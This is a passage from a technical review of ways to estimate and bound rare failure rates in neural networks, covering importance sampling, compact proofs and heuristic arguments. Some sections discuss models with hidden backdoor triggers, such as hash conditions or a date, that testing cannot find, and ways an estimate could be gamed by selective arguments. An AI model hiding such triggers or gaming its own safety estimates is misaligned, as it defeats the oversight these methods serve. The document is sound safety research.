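The fitted correction a·p̂ᶜ + b requires the true rates of other targets, which nobody would have in practice. It also makes importance sampling look better than it is, because when a sampler finds no successful input and returns zero, the correction replaces that zero with b, a value fitted to the benchmark.

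*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the uncorrected estimates on the same models and distributions. Both importance samplers frequently returned zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for those targets.

The two researchers also introduced an activation method, which fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the last layer's activations and draws simulated activations from it. Like the prompt-based method of Eshra and colleagues, it estimates a small probability by multiplying a series of larger ones, but it measures how close the target's logit comes to being the highest instead of how severe a response is.

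Because some methods sometimes return zero, Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite for zero estimates and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. When the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, as in the Itakura–Saito loss, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate.

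Importance sampling's lead in the original experiment therefore seems to depend at least partly on the correction. However, the new method's fitted distribution treats the coordinates as independent, which led to some severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings. The distribution can also give probability to activations that no real input produces. The new method's advantage was concentrated among the rarest targets, whose true rates are the least certain.

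Neither activation method provides an upper bound. A cautious developer might still prefer a method that usually overestimates, but a tendency to overestimate on eight artificial distributions does not guarantee an overestimate in every case.

### Rare answers from larger models

Most other follow-up work fixes the prompt and estimates how often a model's random answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling, using an "unsafe" version of the model as Q. To create this version, they compute the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then add a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes. Both versions assign a probability to every answer, so the weights are easy to calculate. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate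 rates of around 10⁻⁴. The models were of practical size, but these rates are far higher than most in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It generates many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end badly, using the model's internal activations as a guide. Groups that seem more likely to end badly get more copies, and common groups get fewer. If a group holds a single answer with a weight of 0.01, the method might replace it with ten copies weighted 0.001 each, which then continue differently. Each group's total weight stays the same, so if the activations are a poor guide, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

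A perfect guide would give the probability that an unfinished answer will end in failure. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first token, this probability is the failure rate p itself, so calculating it would already solve the problem. Training a guide is also hard, because ordinary sampling yields only about one failure per 1/p answers.

### Triggers that search cannot find

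All of these samplers have to produce a failure before they can give an estimate above zero, which is Wu and Hilton's main reason for continuing with activation methods. They consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text with a particular hash. An importance sampler would therefore return zero for any particular output, whereas treating the bits as random coin tosses gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

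As an estimate of risk, zero would be close enough to 10⁻⁷⁷. The argument is stronger for a shorter code. If a model misbehaves whenever the first 30 bits of the hash are all zero, its failure rate is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, which could matter in a large deployment. A search with 65,536 runs has a 0.006% chance of finding a failure, the same as random sampling, because a near miss doesn't help the search find a failure. Someone who recognised the hash function in the weights could write down the rate immediately.

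Quadratic logit decomposition would probably also return zero here. It uses only last-layer activations, and all the sampled ones would come from inputs that failed the check, so recombining them would not produce a success. The argument therefore supports methods that use the intermediate layers, where the 30 bits might still be separate. Hilton says the methods he hopes for would use these layers much more, and Wu and Hilton describe quadratic logit decomposition only as an early proof of concept.

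It is also unclear how often real networks contain such triggers. An attacker could plant one, but ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a hash function. Hilton's example of a network that misbehaves in 2032 is more natural. Testers who can't write a convincing document from 2032 could randomise the details they don't know, such as the president's name, so that a few of the documents would trigger the misbehaviour. An estimator would not need to find those documents if it could detect that three neurons each respond to one detail and that the network misbehaves when all three are active.

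However, the structure may be as hard to find as the input. Wu notes that cryptographers know how to plant backdoors in classifiers that no efficient test can detect. Hilton accepts that someone may have to point out the relevant structure before an algorithm can use it.

Wu and Hilton's other reason is that developers could train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this means finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. An activation method would offer a new kind of training, but only if lowering the estimate also lowered the true rate. With quadratic logit decomposition, training might instead lower the estimate by exploiting errors in the method's independence assumption.

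In October 2025, Hilton judged that methods that treat the model as a black box were "in the lead" on language models. A purely deductive method would have to find all the structure in a trained model, and there is a great deal of it. His group has since turned to much simpler networks with random weights, which have no such structure.

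## Can an explanation of a network be turned into a proof about it?

The methods described so far can estimate a failure rate, but only a long series of tests without a failure gives an upper bound on it. The strictest guarantee is a mathematical proof that a network fails on at most a certain share of its inputs. Researchers have proved such bounds for very small networks, and in one case they used an explanation of how the networks work to make the proof millions of times shorter. Most of these bounds are still far too loose to rule out rare failures.

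### The brute-force proof

When a network has a finite number of possible inputs, running it on every input and counting the failures proves its exact failure rate. This does not require anyone to understand the network, but it becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which an ordinary computer can check. With twenty numbers there are about 10³⁶. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, estimate that checking them all would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

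A compact proof is a proof of a bound on a network's performance that is much shorter than checking every input. With funding from the Alignment Research Center, Gross and colleagues studied how to construct one from a mechanistic explanation. Each of their proofs combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes the network's weights W and outputs a number B(W), and the argument shows that for any weights at all,

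B(W) ≤ accuracy of the network with weights W.

Running the program on a particular network then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The argument itself is short, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A program that always outputs zero satisfies the inequality without any computation, but its bound is empty, or "vacuous". The brute-force program gives the best possible bound but requires a very large amount of computation.

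### Networks that find the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks differed only in their random starting points and averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each had a single layer with one attention head. The head scores each number, converts the scores to weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average information from the numbers.

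The explanation is that the head attends most to the largest number and copies what it attends to into the output. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, which multiplies its weight by e^1.24, or about 3.4. A 50 therefore gets about 40 times as much weight as a 47 in the same sequence. Neither the order of the numbers nor the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, matters much. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of the four is that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

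### How the explanation shortens the proof

The first reduction in computation comes from the structure of attention. Because the head takes a weighted average, a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31, the program only has to check sequences made from 50, 31 and 12 and sequences made from 50, 31 and 7. It also assumes the least favourable order. There are only 64³ (about 262,000) ways to choose three numbers, however long the sequence is. The resulting "cubic" proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

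To shorten the proof further, the program must avoid checking every combination of three numbers. It can do so because attention grows steeply with the size of the number. If every other number is well below the largest, it makes little difference which numbers they are, so the program can assume the most harmful ones. A gap of one to five is typically enough. When the second-largest number is too close to the largest, the program counts the sequence as a failure even if the network gets it right. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, this happens for about 6.9% of sequences.

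Taking the worst case of each part of the network separately can also combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose the largest number raises one part's contribution by some amount and lowers another's by the same amount. The two effects cancel, but a program that minimises each part separately does not account for this. Moving the average effect from one part to the other before minimising mostly avoids this problem and raises the guaranteed accuracy from 35% to 70%.

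The attention scores form a table with a row and a column for each of the 64 numbers, and computing it means multiplying four matrices. Almost all of the variation follows a single pattern, the rise in score with the size of the number, which is about 600 times stronger than the next pattern. The program can therefore use this pattern and bound the remaining error. The table compares some of the proofs:

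| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time (cubic) | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with each part minimised separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Main attention pattern plus an error bound | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper error bound | 2 million | 31.6% |

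The last two proofs save little or no computation in networks this small, partly because the researchers found no shortcut for the part about copying. They tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for networks that followed the main attention pattern more closely. The tightness of a bound is therefore some measure of an explanation's accuracy.

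The proof saves much more computation on longer sequences. On networks trained to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. Testing all 10³⁶ possible sequences of twenty numbers would be infeasible.

These amounts of computation do not include the work of finding the proof. People had to explain the networks and write the programs by hand. Computing the list of sufficient gaps alone took longer than the brute-force proof, although the researchers expect that a better algorithm would fix this. The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round their results. Gross and colleagues leave that difference to future work.

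### Compounding structureless errors

An explanation never accounts for a trained network completely. The unexplained part often looks like random noise, but a proof has to allow for the worst effect it could have.

Suppose a network scores the correct answer 5 points above the next-highest answer, and there are 100 unexplained contributions, each of which can change this lead by up to 0.1. If their signs are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √100 × 0.1 = 1. But if they all had the same sign, they could reduce the lead by 10. Without a proof that this can't happen, the bound doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even though the network is almost certainly right.

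Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and measured it in one of their networks. After they removed the main patterns from the four matrices behind the attention scores, the product of what remained changed the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 with each step up in the number, so the error is harmless. But to calculate 1.85, the program has to multiply the matrices, which is the work that the proof is meant to avoid. The cheaper bounds are much worse:

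| Calculation | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and check every entry | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply the matrices, then find the most that the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most that each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply the four results | 43 |
| Combine the largest differences within the rows of each matrix | 97 |
| Take the root of the sum of squared entries for each matrix, then multiply the four results | 2,732 |

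With a bound of 43, the proof can't rule out that the head scores a number six steps below the largest higher than the largest itself. A bound of 2,732 is several times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so it rules out nothing.

The researchers also replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random values of similar size, and the maximum error averaged 1.31. Treating the leftovers as random noise would therefore have given roughly the right answer with very little computation. That answer would have been about 30% too low, which is acceptable in an estimate but not in a proof. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such noise fails to build up, in which case better interpretability would not remove the problem. They suggest relaxing worst-case proofs to heuristic arguments, which estimate the typical case.

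### Proofs for other networks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to settle a disagreement about what some networks compute. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton.) The network takes two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Chughtai and colleagues had explained such networks using matrices that represent the rearrangements, while Stander and colleagues had used subsets of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike.

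Wu and colleagues found further structure that accounts for both observations. Their proof has three steps:

1. Use the explanation to construct an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads its closest rival in the idealised network. By symmetry, the lead is the same for every input, so a single run is enough.
3. For each input, bound the difference between the real and idealised outputs. If the lead exceeds this difference, the real network must also be right.

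The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force. Its lower bound on accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 trained networks and zero for about half. On inspection, many of the networks with poor bounds did not fit the explanation. The 55 networks that showed no such deviation had an average bound of 91.7%.

The best proof that Wu and colleagues could construct from Stander's explanation gave a bound of zero for every network. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a good explanation can still yield a poor bound if the proof makes bad use of it. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, and it can reveal more than the usual experiments, in which researchers change part of a network and observe the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's experiments on a network that could not work as Stander described, the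 results still appeared to support Stander's explanation.

The next step would be to construct proofs automatically for larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes using a crosscoder, which is a second network trained to describe the activations in every layer as combinations of a shared list of features. The proof follows the error of this description through the layers. If ε is the bound on the error after one layer, the bound after the next is

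K·ε + δ,

where K is the most by which the next layer can magnify a difference, and δ is the new error introduced there. If K were 3 in every layer, an error in the first layer would count 81 times as much four layers later, whether or not the network really magnifies it.

The researchers tried this on a small language model that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative within a single layer of a certain type but not for the model as a whole. One source of error is that several features affect the same neuron, while the proof considers only the strongest. That feature accounted for 30% of the total effect on average. Training the crosscoder differently raised this to 80%, but the bound for the whole model remained uninformative. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare evaluation methods and favour compact proofs, but they acknowledge that nobody knows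 how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Jaburi also worked on the rearrangement networks.

### One network or an average over many

The average bound over all 100 rearrangement networks was 50.4%, but most of the individual bounds were close to either 0% or 100%. A theorem about the average therefore gives little information about any one of these networks.

A compact proof gives a separate bound for each network. Gross and colleagues contrast this with PAC-Bayes, an older body of theory that gives statistical guarantees about the networks that a random training procedure produces. Suppose the networks from some procedure fail on one input in a million on average. One network in a thousand might still fail on one input in a thousand, while the others never fail. A developer could deploy the bad network, and the theorem would still be true. The same caution applies to any result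 that averages over random weights.

### Verification without an explanation

Neural network verification also uses general algorithms to prove properties of networks, without needing anyone to explain the network first. The field mostly studies local robustness, meaning that no small change to a particular input alters the network's answer. A typical verifier replaces each pixel of an image with a range of values and calculates the range of possible results at each layer. If the correct answer has the highest score throughout the final range, the network is right on every image within those pixel ranges.

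The ranges tend to become too wide because the verifier ignores how the quantities are related, which is also why structureless errors compound. If a network subtracts a pixel value between 0 and 1 from a copy of itself, the result is always zero, but a verifier that tracks the two ranges separately can only show that it lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the region into smaller pieces gives tighter ranges, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of pixels or neurons.

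*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines such verifiers with the search for circuits, the small parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. On several vision models, its algorithms find circuits that provably agree with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. The guarantee covers how well a circuit explains the network near chosen inputs, so it doesn't bound how often the network fails in general.

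Probabilistic verification bounds a network's failure rate by proving that there are no failures in certain regions of its input space. If those regions have a total probability of 1 − δ, the failure rate is at most δ. This requires no sampling, but the bound is small only if the regions cover nearly all of the input distribution. That would be a huge task for a language model, because even with the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models there are about 10¹⁴⁰ possible texts of 30 tokens. Gross and colleagues note that very few large software projects have been formally verified, and none of them is comparable to a large transformer.

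### What a proof about rare failures would need

A guaranteed accuracy of 95% allows a failure rate of up to 5%, so a network with this guarantee might never fail, fail once in a million inputs, or fail once in twenty. Random testing can establish the same bound with 95% confidence after only 60 runs without a failure, whereas the proof establishes it with certainty. The proof also bounds the accuracy on each group of inputs separately, so one can recalculate the total for a different input distribution.

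The task with four numbers has 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 of them (4.7%) unproved on average, although the networks fail on only about 13,000. The networks therefore get most of the unproved sequences right. A proof of a one-in-a-million failure rate could leave only about 17 sequences unproved.

Such a proof would also require understanding details that hardly affect accuracy. Ignoring the sequences in which all four numbers are too small to copy reliably lowers an accuracy bound by about 0.01 percentage points. But those sequences are over a hundred times more common than one in a million, so the proof would have to cover them.

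A proof can rule out even rare failures. If it shows that a network is correct on every input, the failure rate is exactly zero, which testing could establish only by trying them all. Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy bound of 100% for one example network. Such a bound is possible when the correct answer always leads by more than the worst-case error, which is harder to achieve in networks with more layers and more unexplained noise.

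A theorem about catastrophes would have to bound the probability that the detector C outputs 1. Gross and colleagues note that their method applies to any formally defined measure of performance, and they expect upper bounds to be no harder to prove than lower ones. But if the detector is itself a language model, the proof has to cover both networks.

Some failure rates may be easy to estimate but practically impossible to prove. The model with the 30-bit hash trigger has an estimated failure rate of one in a billion, and cryptographers would be very surprised if that were far off. But nobody knows how to prove it for a realistic distribution of texts, except by computing the hashes. Even someone who understood the model perfectly would have only an estimate of its failure rate, not a proof.

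## How can one estimate a network's behaviour by deduction without a proof?

The estimated failure rate of the model with the hash trigger depends on one assumption, that the bits of a hash behave like independent coin tosses. A heuristic argument uses assumptions of this kind wherever a proof cannot be found. One treats quantities as independent until there is a reason to think they are related, and deduces everything else from the network's definition.

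Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic argument for one of the networks that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. However, a heuristic argument can be wrong.

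### The presumption of independence

The basic rule comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we have estimates for the probabilities of two events A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we estimate

Pr[A and B] ≈ Pr[A] × Pr[B].

For numerical quantities, the rule is E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]. One uses this estimate until someone points out a relationship between X and Y. The mathematician Terence Tao stated essentially the same rule in 2012 and, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes, used it to justify the ABC conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory.

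A standard example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A whole number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Summing this probability over every x up to one billion gives an estimate of about 2.6 million pairs.

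However, the two events are related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. If x is a prime above 3, it leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So the chance that x + 2 is not a multiple of 3 is 1/2 instead of 2/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The same reasoning gives a factor of 15/16 for divisibility by 5, and factors closer to 1 for larger primes. Together the corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32 and raise it to 3,425,000. The actual number of pairs is 3,424,506.

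The uncorrected argument would also predict about 2.6 million pairs of primes that differ by one. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Overlooking this one relationship makes the estimate millions of times too high.

### How deduction differs from sampling

Counting twin primes in a few random ranges and extrapolating would also give a good estimate, but for a different reason. Wu illustrates the difference with a program that reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1. Without any information, a reasonable guess is that it outputs 1 on half of its inputs. Suppose someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would suggest that the program almost always outputs 1. A purely deductive estimate treats the 100 outputs as known and still gives every other input an even chance:

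(100 + ½(2ⁿ − 100)) / 2ⁿ.

With 50 input bits, this differs from one half by less than one part in a trillion. If the program does always output 1, the deductive estimate is much worse, and it will improve only when someone finds the feature of the program that produces the 1s. Wu accepts that extrapolation from examples is often more convincing. He also notes that removing the randomness would not make sampling deductive, because someone who runs the program on a fixed list of random-looking inputs must still assume that the other inputs are similar.

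### Mean and covariance propagation

We can apply the presumption of independence to a network by starting with the distribution of its inputs and working out how each step changes it. The simplest method, mean propagation, tracks only the mean of each intermediate quantity. When the network adds two quantities, the method adds their means, which is always exact. When the network multiplies two quantities, the method multiplies their means, which is exact only if the quantities are uncorrelated. For example, if z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates the mean of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true mean is 1.

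Covariance propagation also tracks the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair:

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y].

The mean of a product is then exactly E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y), which gives the right answer for z². But finding the covariance between this product and another quantity requires knowing how three quantities vary together. The method assumes that they are jointly Gaussian, so their means and covariances determine everything else about them. Christiano and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances, so it adds the least further structure. Cumulant propagation extends the method to relationships among three or more quantities.

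A network with n intermediate quantities has about n²/2 covariances. To save computation, an analyst can list the pairs that matter and set the other covariances to zero. This list is a simple form of advice, a short description of the network's structure that the estimation algorithm takes as input.

Wu applies covariance propagation to networks that alternate between linear steps and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Each layer takes three steps:

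1. Calculate the effect of the linear step x → Ax + c. The mean becomes Aμ + c and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance after the ReLU. A coordinate with mean m and standard deviation s gets the new mean mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. The new covariances have no simple formula, but a computer can find them with two-dimensional numerical integration.
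3. Replace the resulting distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, and continue to the next layer.

The replacement in step 3 is necessary because the outputs of a ReLU are never negative, so they can't be exactly Gaussian. Without the replacement, the calculation would be exact, but the distribution would soon become too complicated to describe.

Wu calls any method of this form a deduction-projection estimator. It alternates between exact calculation (deduction) and replacing a complicated distribution with a similar one from a simpler family (projection). The family can be Gaussian, but others also work. For example, mixtures of several Gaussians can represent more complicated shapes but require more computation.

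### An example with two neurons

A network with two neurons shows what covariance propagation gets right and wrong. Its input x is a standard Gaussian, its neurons are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and its output is a + b. One neuron always equals |x| and the other is zero, so the output is |x|.

Each neuron has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Its mean square is 0.5, because x² averages 1 and each neuron accounts for half of that. Each neuron's variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The output has a mean of 0.798, and if a and b were independent, its variance would be 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682.

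But a and b are never both positive, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Including it gives

Var(a + b) = 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.159 = 0.363,

which is the true variance of |x|.

Now suppose that the network fails when its output exceeds some threshold. Covariance propagation estimates the failure rate by treating the output as Gaussian. The table compares the true rate with the estimates from the correct variance and from the variance under independence:

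| Failure threshold | True rate | Gaussian, variance 0.363 (correct) | Gaussian, variance 0.682 (independence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.00013 | 0.0038 |
| 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

With the correct mean and variance, the estimate is about 20 times too low at a threshold of 3 and 360,000 times too low at 5, because the Gaussian's tail is too thin. The wrong variance gives better estimates only because it is too large, which happens to compensate for the thin tail. Those estimates are still too high at a threshold of 3 and too low at 5.

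The mean and variance constrain the tail only loosely. A distribution with a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.363 can exceed 3 with any probability from zero to almost 7%. The Gaussian is one such distribution, but it is a poor choice here, since it also gives |x| a 9% chance of being negative. Estimating rare behaviour therefore requires more information about the distribution than its mean and covariance.

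Sampling would do better at the threshold of 3, where 10,000 runs would produce about 27 failures and measure the rate to within about 20%. But a different deduction gives the exact rate. The output exceeds 3 exactly when x is above 3 or below −3. Each event has a probability of 0.00135 and they can't happen together, so the rate is 0.0027. This works because the deduction treats positive and negative inputs separately, whereas the projection merges them into one bell curve.

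An error in the tail can also become an error in the mean at the next layer. Suppose the network has another neuron, ReLU(|x| − 3), which is active only when the output exceeds 3. Covariance propagation would estimate its average activation as 0.000019, but the true value is 0.00076, about 40 times higher. A catastrophe detector also responds only to rare outputs, so its estimated average would be sensitive to such errors.

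Covariance propagation can still be extremely accurate about rare events when the Gaussian assumption holds. In Wu's example, a network computes ReLU(x − 10) from a standard Gaussian input, so its output is positive with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Covariance propagation gets this right, while sampling could not distinguish the network from one that always outputs zero.

The presumption of independence can also give nearly correct estimates of typical behaviour while being wrong about rare behaviour. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls on a frictionless table, all starting on the left half and moving at the same speed in random directions. If the balls are independent, each soon has almost exactly a 50% chance of being on the left, and the remaining bias shrinks exponentially with time. But if all 15 happen to move almost straight up and down and start far enough apart, they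 stay on the left without ever colliding. The independence assumption misses this case, which eventually accounts for most of the bias because its probability shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, where t is time.

### Surprise accounting

Several heuristic arguments may describe the same network, so researchers need a way to compare them. The Alignment Research Center proposes surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of a network's behaviour an explanation leaves unexplained, and adds the cost of the explanation itself:

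total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so an event with an even chance has one bit of surprise. The surprise of an explanation is roughly the number of coincidences or free choices it contains. An explanation with less surprise is better.

The Center's example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible combinations. It consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, arranged in two halves that feed a final gate. Three explanations have the following costs:

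- With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs had an even chance of being TRUE, so the total is 256 bits.
- Noticing that the final gate is an OR costs 1 bit, because it could equally have been an AND. An OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits. The total is 107 bits.
- Comparing the halves shows that one is the exact negation of the other. This costs another 22 bits, 15 for matching the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for matching the other gates. Any statement combined by OR with its own negation is TRUE, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

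The second explanation gets credit even though it doesn't prove anything. A list of all 256 outputs would be a proof, but in this accounting it would be no better than no explanation, because every entry is another unexplained fact.

The Center hopes to find explanations of neural networks automatically, by adjusting the parameters of a general explanation to minimise the total surprise. Such an explanation might mainly cover common behaviour. A reply in the online discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* suggests adjusting it further with an objective that focuses on the tails of the distribution.

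The number of bits also depends on the alternatives. The final OR gate adds one bit only if the only alternative was an equally likely AND gate. For a trained network, the right alternatives are much less clear.

### What a coherent estimator must satisfy

In the examples so far, a person decided which relationships to include. Christiano and colleagues want a single program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes any mathematical quantity and any set of formal arguments and returns a best guess. It would play the same role for heuristic arguments that a proof checker plays for proofs. It would not have to find the arguments, only to give each one the right weight. They propose six conditions:

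- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If someone can prove that X is never negative, some argument keeps its estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the program receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
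- If no argument relates X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator that satisfies all six. Covariance propagation with some pairs left out can violate the condition about proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If the covariance of X with Z is unknown, the method sets it to zero. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square is never negative. Replacing −1.2 with zero would discard information and break the rule about sums. Using 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance gives a sensible 0.42. But the same problem arises for relationships among more quantities, and the researchers knew of no fix for those that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

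*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) argues that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Before any calculation, each digit is expected to average 4.5, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. Calculating that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and calculating all 20 gives the exact answer, 78. If the estimator could have predicted this fall at the start, its first estimate should have been lower.

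Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The first formal version of the requirement, iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The current estimate should be the best guess of any later, better-informed estimate. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated, as calculated by the estimator itself, with its estimates of other quantities from the same arguments or fewer. If the two were correlated, adding a multiple of the other estimate would reduce the error.

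An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation trivially by treating questions about its own output as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider an objective test they call accuracy, which requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a specified distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with a chosen set of predictors. However, they prove that finding an accurate linear estimator for the average product of several Gaussian variables is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. Approximate accuracy is achievable under some assumptions about the predictors, but they leave the general case open.

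Wu regards the universal estimator as an aspiration and studies estimators designed for particular kinds of networks. These estimators can be useful without satisfying every condition, but researchers then have to check their accuracy for each kind of network.

### An estimate that new arguments can change

An estimate is not a guarantee if a later argument can overturn it, and the change can be drastic. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, including about three where a and b are at most a million. The estimated probability that a solution exists is therefore 100%. But a more careful analysis, described in the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues, shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability drops to 0%.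 The original estimate allowed for chance but not for the possibility that the independence assumption was wrong, and an estimated failure rate of one in a trillion would have the same weakness.

Selective arguments can also bias an estimate. Suppose a quantity is the sum of many terms that are each +1 or −1. Someone who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate far above the true value, even though every argument is valid. Having a second person argue the opposite side doesn't always help, because one side may have more effective arguments available. A developer who wanted a low estimated failure rate could exploit this. An estimate is therefore more credible if its arguments come from a systematic search than from someone with an interest in the result.

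The Alignment Research Center argues that a thorough search for structure can make a conclusion robust even if it doesn't rule out every possible structure. There is some support for this in mathematics, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for over 75% of the conjectures. But they warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition of a valid argument they can't tell how often equally convincing arguments would support false claims. No one has defined how thorough a search of a neural network would have to be, either.

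A heuristic argument therefore can't lower the 3/N bound from testing, but it can estimate, under stated assumptions, how far the true rate lies below that bound. Sampling can test some of these assumptions. In the two-neuron example, the Gaussian with the correct variance predicts about 230 outputs above 2 in 10,000 runs, but the network would produce about 455. A developer who saw this discrepancy would have reason not to trust the Gaussian's estimate for outputs above 5.

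## Can analysing a network always do as well as sampling it?

Covariance propagation underestimated the failure rate in the two-neuron example, but a different mechanistic estimate was exact. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network, some mechanistic estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, as long as the estimation algorithm receives suitable advice about the network's structure.

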